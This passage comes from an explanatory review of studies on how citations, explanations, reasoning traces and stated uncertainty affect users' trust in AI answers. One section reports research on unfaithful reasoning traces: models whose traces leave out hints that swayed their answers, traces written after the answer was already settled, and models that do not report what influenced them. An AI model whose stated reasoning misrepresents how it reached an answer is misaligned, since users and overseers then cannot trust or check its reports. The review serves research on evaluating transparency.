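In the 2024 sessions, participants clicked on about one source per question with an answer engine and nearly four with Google. Google shows many more links, and its users have to open some of them to get an answer, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in diligence. The researchers also encouraged participants to explore the links, so people at home probably open fewer.

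Participants clicked on an average of 1.72 sources when the question they put to an answer engine went against their own opinion, and 0.48 when it matched, as when someone in favour of zoos asked "Why should zoos exist?" If this is typical, citations mainly protect people from false claims they already doubt, and offer little protection from those they want to believe.

### Experiments on citations and trust

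*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own and got answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. "Valid" citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer, so they were relevant but were not the sources the model had used to write it. "Random" citations came from other participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

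Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Answers with random citations earned less trust than answers with valid ones. The number of citations had a small effect, explaining only about 0.7% of the variation in ratings, as calculated from the reported test statistics. The test also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

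Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when a participant held the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people who check are already doubtful. But checking can also give people good reason to doubt an answer, as when a participant who asked about the moon saw the address of a cookery site. Both explanations probably hold for some answers. Random citations seem to increase trust only when people don't check them, since average trust when participants did check them was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for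 answers without citations.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Everyone read the same nine Google AI summaries, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 785 saw them with clickable links, and a comparison group of 814 saw them without. Other groups saw further features, including highlighting of uncertain passages. Participants rated each response from 1 to 7 on the five message-credibility items, which measure the perceived trustworthiness of answers rather than trust in the system. The researchers averaged the five ratings, and Cronbach's alpha was above 0.87 for every topic.

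Links raised the average trust rating by 0.091 points on the seven-point scale, less than a tenth of the typical spread between ratings. Willingness to share the answer with a friend rose by 0.121. The effect on trust was significant for three of the nine topics. The main analysis, like that of Ding and colleagues, did not account for each person giving several ratings. But Li and Aral also reshuffled the group assignments at random to see how often chance would produce an effect of this size, and got a p-value of 0.030. The effect is probably real, though too small to matter much for any one answer.

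The finding that attracted the most attention is that answers with an invalid link were rated about as highly as answers with only valid links. For seven of the topics, participants in the links group saw either an answer with only valid links or the same answer with one link replaced by a broken link (five topics) or a link to an irrelevant page (two topics). Ratings were 0.021 points lower with the replaced link, with an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.01, which is consistent with no effect or a very small one.

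However, the answer itself did not change, and its other links still worked. The experiment shows that one bad link among several goes unnoticed, but not that people would trust an answer in which every link was bad. Nor does it show that their trust was misplaced, since a broken link does not make a true answer false. Participants also had little chance to react, because they could discover the broken link only by opening it. Those with links made only 0.33 more clicks per page than those without, or about one extra click for every three answers.

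### Notes that reveal the weaker answer

The experiments on links tested whether people notice bad sources unaided. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) instead told people which answers had sources. Crowd workers compared two answers to the same question, one based on relevant passages and the other deliberately weaker, and chose the one they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with truthful notes and chose again. For some questions, the notes listed the passages behind the better answer and stated that the other one had "no traceable origin". For others, the notes linked individual statements to sources or pointed out aspects of the topic that the weaker answer had left out.

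Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 with notes. In 69 cases, a worker switched from the weaker answer to the better one. The rest of the increase must have come mainly from workers who had rated the two equally.

The procedure may have caused some of this change. Asking people the same question again right after giving them one new piece of information suggests that the information should matter. The wording of the notes also made clear which answer the researchers considered worse. A wish to give the expected response would explain why people favoured the better answer so consistently, whereas random changes of mind would not.

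The study had no group that answered twice without notes, which would have shown how many people change their minds anyway, and no group that saw the notes from the start, which would have removed the hint that comes from being asked again. The closest available comparison is between kinds of note. Per 100 comparisons, 27 workers switched to the better answer after seeing links for individual statements, 23 after seeing a list of passages, and 19 after seeing a note about missing aspects, which contained no information about sources. If repeating the question had caused all 19 of those switches by itself, sources would have added only four to eight more. That estimate is too low, since the notes about missing aspects were informative too, but it shows how much the measured effect of sources depends on a comparison that the study did not make. The questions also differed between the kinds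 of note.

Six of the 21 workers completed every task and supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result mostly reflects their habits. Even with notes, workers did not choose the better answer in 135 cases. Many preferred the answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice, and some wrote that sources were irrelevant to subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best.

### Why sources sometimes raise trust and sometimes reduce errors

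Ding and colleagues, as well as Li and Aral, found that people trust answers more when they come with sources, almost regardless of the sources' quality. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, an invented system, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The table compares the conditions.

| Study | What the sources contained | How often people looked | Outcome | Effect of sources |
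|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant pages or unrelated ones | Hovered over links in 9.8% of answers | One trust rating | Higher trust, less so with unrelated pages |
| Li and Aral | Google's own links, sometimes with one broken or irrelevant | About one extra click per three answers | Five ratings of the answer | Ratings up by 0.091 points out of 7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Real, relevant and mostly accurate pages | Opened a link in 26% of cases | Final answers to factual questions | Agreement with right answers up 6.2 points, with wrong answers down 10.0 |
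| Łajewska and Balog | Supporting passages, or a note that none existed | Notes appeared beside the answers | Choice between two answers | Better answer chosen more often, but no control group |

The content of the sources is probably the most important difference. Theta's links led to accurate pages, which could contradict a wrong answer. A broken link or a page about something else can at most make a reader suspicious.

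People also have to open the links. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study had more reason to do so than Li and Aral's, because they had to settle on an answer rather than only give an opinion of a text. But opening links may not account for the whole benefit. When Theta was wrong, people who didn't open the links were still right more often than people who saw no links (24.2% against about 19.5%). This gap could be due to chance, or the presence of sources may have encouraged some people to think again.

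Finally, the studies measured different things, and attitudes and behaviour can move in opposite directions. Theta's sources made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, although fewer people accepted its wrong answers. If Kim and colleagues had recorded only confidence, their results would have resembled Li and Aral's. Sources generally make answers feel more reliable, and accurate ones also help some people catch errors, so the findings are compatible.

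An experiment could test this directly by pairing right and wrong answers with pages that support them, contradict them or have nothing to do with them, and recording trust ratings, opened links and final answers for the same people. Until someone runs it, a rough calculation helps to connect audits with behaviour. The share of wrong answers that users catch by opening a source is

share caught = share of wrong answers with a contradicting source × share of those sources that users open × share of openings in which they notice and accept the correction.

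Suppose that half of a system's wrong answers link to a page that contradicts them. Suppose also that users open such a page 26% of the time, the rate at which Kim and colleagues' participants opened links, and that half of those who open it change their minds. Users would then catch 6.5% of the wrong answers by opening links. If every wrong answer linked to a contradicting page, they would still catch only 13%. Showing the relevant passage next to the answer could help more, because users would not have to open anything, but not if the system shows only passages that agree with its answer.

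## Measuring whether explanations show users how an answer was reached

Cited pages can help users decide whether an answer is true, but they do not show how the system reached it. Developers try to show this with explanations, such as a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its final answer. A developer who says that explanations make a system transparent could mean that users feel informed, that users can do something useful with the explanation, or that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the answer. These claims need different tests because an explanation can pass one and fail another.

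Suppose a user types, "I think it was Neil Armstrong, but who was the first man on the moon?" The system answers "Neil Armstrong" and explains that NASA's records name him. The user feels informed, and the explanation is true and easy to check. But if the system would have answered "Buzz Aldrin" to someone who suggested Aldrin, the explanation is not faithful, because the answer came from the user's suggestion rather than from NASA's records.

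### Whether users feel informed

To measure whether explanations show users how an answer was reached, researchers usually use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The paper defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, and lets them judge when to trust the system. Researchers then average the ratings, as Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) did in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, a study in which 196 people judged image classifiers.

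Little evidence supports the scale. Thirty-five people at a meeting of researchers on explainable AI judged which of nine draft items were essential. Hoffman and colleagues then dropped the item about irrelevant details because many found it confusing. That item was the only unfavourable statement, so people who tend to agree with everything now get high scores. The scale's Cronbach's alpha was 0.86.

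Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones by asking eight volunteers to rate both kinds, on subjects such as how cruise control works. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. The scale's eight ratings, each from 1 to 5, can total at most 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, whereas a language model's bad explanations are usually fluent and detailed.

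Even a well-validated version would measure only users' feeling of understanding. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared that feeling with performance. They trained programs to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly, and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time with the best of four kinds of explanation, and 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% with the others. Their ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the four kinds. Playing a game is very different from answering questions, but the researchers knew each program's true goal and could check people's answers against it.

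### Whether users can predict the system's answers

If an explanation has taught people how a system works, they should be better at predicting what it will do next. In a prediction test, participants see a question and the system's answer, then predict its answer to a changed version of the question. They do this with and without the explanation, and

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it.

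Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. Participants have to predict what the system will say, even if they think it will be wrong.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test with 28 people and yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered. One question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and its changed version asked about a sports car. With explanations, people's confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Participants always predicted without the explanation first and then with it, so practice may also have contributed.

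Participants' comments show that some explanations helped by stating a rule that also answered the changed question. For example, one participant read that US schools provide free or cheap lunches to eligible students and used this to work out the answer to a follow-up about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations included a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the changed question, and a few people abandoned a correct prediction because of it.

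The choice of changed questions affects the result. When the change was from "all birds" to "some birds" or similar, people already predicted the system's answer correctly 82% of the time without an explanation, so explanations could improve their predictions only a little. Many assumed that the system would give the same answer. A fair test therefore needs enough changed questions on which the system's answer changes. It also needs a condition without explanations, because people who know the subject can predict an accurate system's answers by answering the questions correctly themselves.

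Longer answers are harder to test this way. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations improved predictions of how a model would summarise news, but helped much less in predicting its medical suggestions. They suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones, which is a serious limitation for question answering.

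### Whether users can spot errors

In an error-spotting test, researchers plant mistakes in some explanations and leave others intact. They have to report both how many mistakes people find and how often people see mistakes that are not there, because someone who calls every explanation faulty would find every mistake.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats for GPT-5's reasoning on 50 people from university classes, using problems that involved arithmetic, logic and facts. The table shows which format people preferred overall, how often they reported an error in a correct trace, and how often they picked the step with the planted error.

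| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no step-by-step reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| The majority answer from several attempts, with one attempt shown | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

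People liked the plan best but found errors much more easily in plain steps. A developer who asked users for their favourite format would have chosen one of the worst for finding errors. Ratings of individual traces were a better guide, since people also rated plain steps easiest to understand.

Each participant judged only one trace per format for errors, so these percentages come from small numbers of judgments. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five false alarms in 26 judgments, which is no real difference. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance. The last two formats are not fully comparable with the others, because only those two had errors planted in the factual problems.

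*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test in which 800 people each read one explanation of an AI's moral judgment about a pictured scene. People reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. They caught 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions, where the explanation skipped an important premise or step. After subtracting the 15.5% false-alarm rate, people caught omissions less than half as often as either of the other errors. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

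Moral questions have no agreed answers, so people may be more alert when they check facts. But people's difficulty noticing omissions matters for transparency in any subject. An explanation that leaves out the real reason for an answer, as in the Armstrong example, may contain no false statement, so even careful readers have almost no way of noticing the omission.

### Whether the explanation is faithful

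*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a reasoning trace as faithful if it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace is not necessarily valid, since a model can accurately report a bad argument or write a flawless one that had no influence on its answer. Evaluators cannot tell whether a trace is faithful by reading it, so they intervene, in three main ways, and see whether the answer changes.

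**Change the stated reason.** Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Asked to explain a piece of code, it wrote that the function randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. With those names, it made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. The effect of the names is therefore

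26/30 − 1/30 = 83 percentage points,

which supports the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues count a claimed cause as confirmed if the change moves the rate by at least 50 points and as refuted if it moves it by 15 or less. They repeat each question 30 times because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

Evaluators can test whether a trace is faithful by adding a hint, such as "I think the answer is B", and looking for cases in which the hint changes the answer. A faithful trace would mention the hint. This test is easy to run and gives a clear result, but the result applies only to hints. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 points in tests with planted hints and only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

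Evaluators alter the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it, then let the model finish. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace necessary if altering it changes the answer, sufficient if it determines the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the question that affected the answer. For example, a trace is incomplete if it cites NASA but omits the user's hint when that hint affected the answer.

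An unchanged answer is ambiguous in all of these tests. If the hint and the model's training both favour Armstrong, removing the hint doesn't change the answer, even though the hint may have contributed to it. A changed answer is also hard to interpret if the edit altered several things at once.

### What researchers have found about reasoning traces

Recent results vary with the model, the question and the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness score for that model could fall anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of hints. The paper also describes a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the researchers tested only one kind of hint.

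Traces can also be misleading about when a model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks, looking inside each model for when it had settled on an answer. This often differed from when the trace reached the answer. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing reasoning. The models were fairly small, and the method may miss answers that a model stores in a more complex form.

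*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found the opposite problem. The trace influenced the models' answers, but the models did not report this when asked about their reasoning afterwards.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer, as it probably does for a long calculation. A model can answer most everyday factual questions, such as "Who was the first man on the moon?", without any written steps. If the pattern holds, traces are least dependable for the questions people ask most often.

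### How faithful each kind of display can be

Developers can show users several things besides a trace, and some of them are easier to make faithful.

| What the system shows | How faithful it can be | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | An exact record of what the search step supplied, but not of what the model used | Remove or alter a passage and ask again |
| Database query in plain words | The query is an exact record of the lookup, but the wording may misdescribe it | Compare the wording with the query on data where a misreading would change the result |
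| Reasoning trace | Varies with the model and the question | Plant hints; alter the trace |
| Summary of the trace | At most as faithful as the trace, and it may omit the decisive step | Plant hints; compare the summary with the trace |
| Justification written afterwards | Right only if the writer infers the real reason | Change the stated reason and ask again |

Explanations are easier to check in database systems. If a system describes its query as "the earliest date in the table of moonwalks", a developer can compare that description with the query itself. A user who asked about the first moonwalk and reads "the earliest lunar orbit" can see that the system misunderstood, even without being able to read queries. But the description does not explain why the system interpreted the question that way.

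When a system explains an answer with retrieved passages, it must show the passages that the search step gave the model. Pages that another program matches to the answer afterwards may support it, but the model did not use them to produce it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the original reasoning traces. Outside evaluators can still plant hints, but if the summary does not mention a hint, they cannot tell whether the original trace did.

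A justification written after the answer has the weakest connection to it. Karvonen and colleagues tried training models to explain their own behaviour, with mixed results.

### An experiment on traces and "false trust"

Palod and colleagues tested which of these displays help people who cannot check an answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

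The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays: the answer only, the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification, or arguments for and against the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which had not produced the answers, wrote the justifications and the arguments.

Their main measure is

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

This is not the same as overreliance, which divides by all the wrong answers instead. If p is again the system's accuracy, and R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers that users accept, then

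false trust = (1 − p) × W / (p × R + (1 − p) × W).

False trust depends heavily on p. With the trace, people accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, which gives false trust of 41.9% in this experiment. At the same acceptance rates, false trust would be 7.4% for a system that was right 90% of the time and 68.4% for one that was right 25% of the time. Researchers therefore cannot compare false trust between studies unless the systems were equally accurate. Within a study, the ranking of displays by false trust depends only on the ratio of W to R, so it is the same for any accuracy.

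The table also gives the difference between R and W, which measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The last column gives the share of responses in which people said the display helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
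| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces and justifications are persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. They add that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

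The figures for traces do not fit this. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Another table in the paper implies slightly different rates but the same pattern, with acceptance rising from 61% to 76% for right answers and from about 53% to 55% for wrong ones. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well with traces as with arguments for and against. The paper also states that traces and justifications increased false trust relative to the answer alone, but false trust was highest for the answer alone. The researchers attribute that to participants' limited knowledge.

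The significance tests do not support the conclusion either. Each test compares a display with the arguments for and against, so none compares traces with the answer alone. Traces and arguments did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.93) or in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14). The arguments led to significantly more correct judgments than the answer alone (p = 0.032), but the paper's simpler comparison of the same two groups gives a gain of 7.3 points with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so even this gain is uncertain.

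The groups are too small to settle the matter in favour of traces either. Each rate comes from about 100 judgments. Traces improved the difference between R and W by 15 points, with an interval of roughly −4 to 34 if the judgments are treated as independent. The interval for the arguments is almost identical. Half the judgments concern four problems that everyone saw, so a different choice of problems could change the results.

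The abstract's criticism has more support when applied to justifications. People who saw justifications accepted significantly more wrong answers than people who saw both sides (58.0% against 46.9%, p = 0.017). This resembles the result of the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which supporting details raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. But this comparison is one of a dozen tests on judgments of correctness, and one or two of that many p-values may well fall below 0.05 by chance.

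Which display is better also depends on how often the system is right. Traces lead to more correct judgments than arguments for and against if the system is right more than about half the time, according to the formula for correct final answers used for Theta's displays. If the system were right 90% of the time, 72% of judgments would be correct with traces and 66% with arguments for and against.

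The clearest result was that people rated the justification most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though the model that wrote it had not produced the answer. They rated the trace least helpful, although it was the only display that came directly from the answering process. Ratings for the justification and the trace each differed significantly from those for the arguments for and against (p < 0.001). A developer who measured transparency with this question would therefore choose the justification, which had the weakest claim to faithfulness.

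### Choosing a test for a claim of transparency

The test should follow from what the developer wants to claim.

| Claim | Suitable test | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Users find the explanations satisfying | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Experts' opinions of the explanations |
| Users understand how the system behaves | Predictions of its answers to changed questions, with and without explanations | Ratings of understanding or confidence |
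| Explanations help users catch mistakes | Planted errors and intact explanations; acceptance of right and wrong answers | Preferences; false trust alone |
| The explanation shows why the system gave this answer | Changing the stated reason, planting hints or altering the trace, with repeated runs | Any study that only asks people to read explanations |

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), by the researchers who developed the satisfaction scale, draws some of the same distinctions. It treats satisfaction, users' understanding of the system, trust and performance as separate things to measure.

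Faithfulness tests need no participants and cost little, so it makes sense to run them first. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one behaviour at about one or two dollars. The test questions should resemble the ones users ask, since a trace that is faithful for long calculations may not be for simple facts. An explanation that fails may still be worth showing, because it can contain facts that help people catch a wrong answer. But the developer should label it as an argument for the answer, not as an account of how the system reached it.

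## Measuring the effect of stated uncertainty and of declining to answer

Users who know where an answer came from and how the system reached it may still not know how likely it is to be right. A system can express uncertainty with a number ("70% sure"), a phrase ("I'm not sure, but I think it was Neil Armstrong") or coloured highlighting on the less certain passages, or it can decline to answer. Any of these can fail because the system expresses too much or too little uncertainty, or because users misread it.

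### Calibration and discrimination

Evaluators compare the system's stated confidence with its accuracy. A system that gives 100 answers as "70% sure" is well calibrated if about 70 of them are right. Evaluators also compare users' confidence in the answers with the system's accuracy. If users give answers an average 85% chance of being right, but only 70% are right, they overestimate the system's accuracy by 15 points.

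An average gap can conceal errors that cancel out. Suppose users give half the answers a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and 70% of each half are right. Their average confidence equals the accuracy, but they are 20 points out on every answer. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × size of the gap in that group).

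The users with the 15-point gap might have rated 100 answers like this:

| Users' confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 |
| 70% | 40 | 25 | 62.5% | 7.5 |
| Average 85% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 15 |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 15 points. It equals the average gap here because users are too confident in both groups.

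Users could have no calibration error and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by giving every answer a 70% chance of being right when 70% are right. Researchers measure this ability, called discrimination, with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The table contains 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 675 pairs, and 1,050 are ties, so the AUC is (675 + 525) / 2,100, or 0.57.

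### What people infer from an answer's wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both properties in 301 US participants. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, but did not show it to participants.

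In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but participants' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, but the size of this error depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This is less of a problem for the AUC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

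In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations of three lengths, which the models had written to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident when the explanation sounded surer and when it was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long versions, typically around 100 words, and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

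Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a system's wording matched its internal confidence, using only the responses from participants who happened to have seen the matching version. Calibration and discrimination both improved in this subset, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better one. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

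This was a simulation, and no participant used a system whose wording was consistently informative. People who used such a system might learn to pay more attention to its wording.

The choice of phrase also affects reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of trivia answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The large differences are more dependable. If a system used "I'm not sure, maybe it's" for answers that were right 60% of the time, users like these would reject nearly all the correct answers.

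### Phrases of doubt in answers to medical questions

Phrases that express uncertainty have a weaker effect when an answer also contains an explanation and links. Some of the same researchers tested this before the experiment with Theta. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 US crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to an invented AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from Copilot responses of July 2023, and half were wrong.

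In two groups, half the answers began with a phrase expressing doubt, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so answers with one were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| What people saw | People | Agreement with the system | Correct final answers | Willingness to use it (1 to 5) |
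|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt in half the answers | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt in half the answers | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No system | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

Answers that expressed doubt in the first person significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy, compared with answers that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not significant. People without the system did best, because the system was wrong half the time and people without it nearly always searched for themselves.

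Expressing doubt at random can make people's final answers more accurate because it leads them to rely less on a poor system when they have a better source. The next table shows the percentage of correct final answers in the two groups that saw doubt.

| Phrase | System right, no phrase | System right, phrase | System wrong, no phrase | System wrong, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
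| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

On individual answers, the impersonal phrase had the larger effect. The first-person group did better overall partly because its members were more careful with answers that expressed no doubt. When such an answer was wrong, they still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any doubt. First-person doubt may have made them warier of the whole system, or the groups may have differed by chance. The two groups that saw doubt did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the study is weak evidence that developers should prefer the first person.

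The break-even calculation for explanations also works for phrases of doubt. The first-person phrase led to a loss of 3.0 points when the system was right and a gain of 8.4 points when it was wrong, so it helps on answers that are right less than 8.4/11.4, or about 74%, of the time. For the impersonal phrase, the threshold is about 57%. Both thresholds are rough and apply only to people who can look elsewhere. A system's calibration still matters, because expressing doubt about an answer that is almost certainly right does more harm than good.

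The phrase that raised people's accuracy most also made them less willing to use the system. Their ratings of its trustworthiness hardly changed (3.90 when the system expressed no doubt and 3.86 when it expressed doubt in the first person). A developer who wanted people to keep using the product might therefore remove the phrase, even though it helped users.

Stated uncertainty may help by prompting people to check answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the answers with an uncertainty phrase and 23% of those without. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) found that "I'm not sure" raised the share of answers whose source people opened from 30% to 70%, but their pilot study had only six participants.

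### Highlighting and overall confidence figures

In their experiment on AI search, Li and Aral highlighted the less certain passages of answers in orange for some participants and, for others, also highlighted the more certain ones in green. Both versions lowered trust and willingness to share the answer. People also spent less time on the highlighted answers, whereas the medical answers that expressed doubt tended to take people longer.

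According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low". The experiment shows this only for doubtful passages, which were marked in orange, because no group saw only the green highlighting used for confident passages. Trust fell less when people saw both colours than when they saw only orange, so green may even have raised trust and offset some of orange's effect.

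Schmitt, Wambsganss and Janson (2022), in *Designing for Conversational System Trustworthiness*, tested the effect of stating a single confidence figure for the whole system. In a field experiment, 104 students used a chatbot to answer eight questions about their university course, such as what happens if they miss a deadline. For about half of them, the chatbot repeatedly stated that its "system confidence" was 70% or 90%. Average trust was 4.27 out of 7 with the statement and 4.14 without it, but the difference was not significant. Students who saw the statement did score higher on the questions, with 11.5 out of 14 compared with 10.4.

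The result for trust is weak evidence that stated confidence has no effect. The researchers planned the sample to detect only large effects, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.7. In addition, the percentage referred to how certain the program had to be that it had recognised a question, so a student who took "90%" to mean nine right answers in ten would have misunderstood it.

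Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. A phrase or a coloured passage can help users decide which answers to doubt, but a figure that stays the same for every answer cannot. Users also need a way to act on their doubt. The people with medical questions could search the web, while those in the multiple-choice experiments could rely only on their own knowledge, and their answers did not improve.

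The studies also measured different outcomes. Li and Aral asked people to rate answers but not to judge whether they were true, so the fall in trust could reflect sensible caution or needless suspicion. In the medical experiment, willingness to use the system fell while accuracy rose, and in the course experiment, trust barely changed while scores improved. A change in average trust therefore cannot show whether displaying confidence works.

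### Scoring right, wrong and declined answers

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is too low. Evaluators then need to measure both the share of questions it answers, called coverage, and its accuracy on those questions. They can plot accuracy against coverage by gradually lowering the confidence required to answer. If confidence predicts correctness, the curve starts high and falls as the system answers harder questions. A flat curve means that confidence is unrelated to correctness, so declining loses correct answers without improving accuracy.

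Consider two systems that each receive 100 questions:

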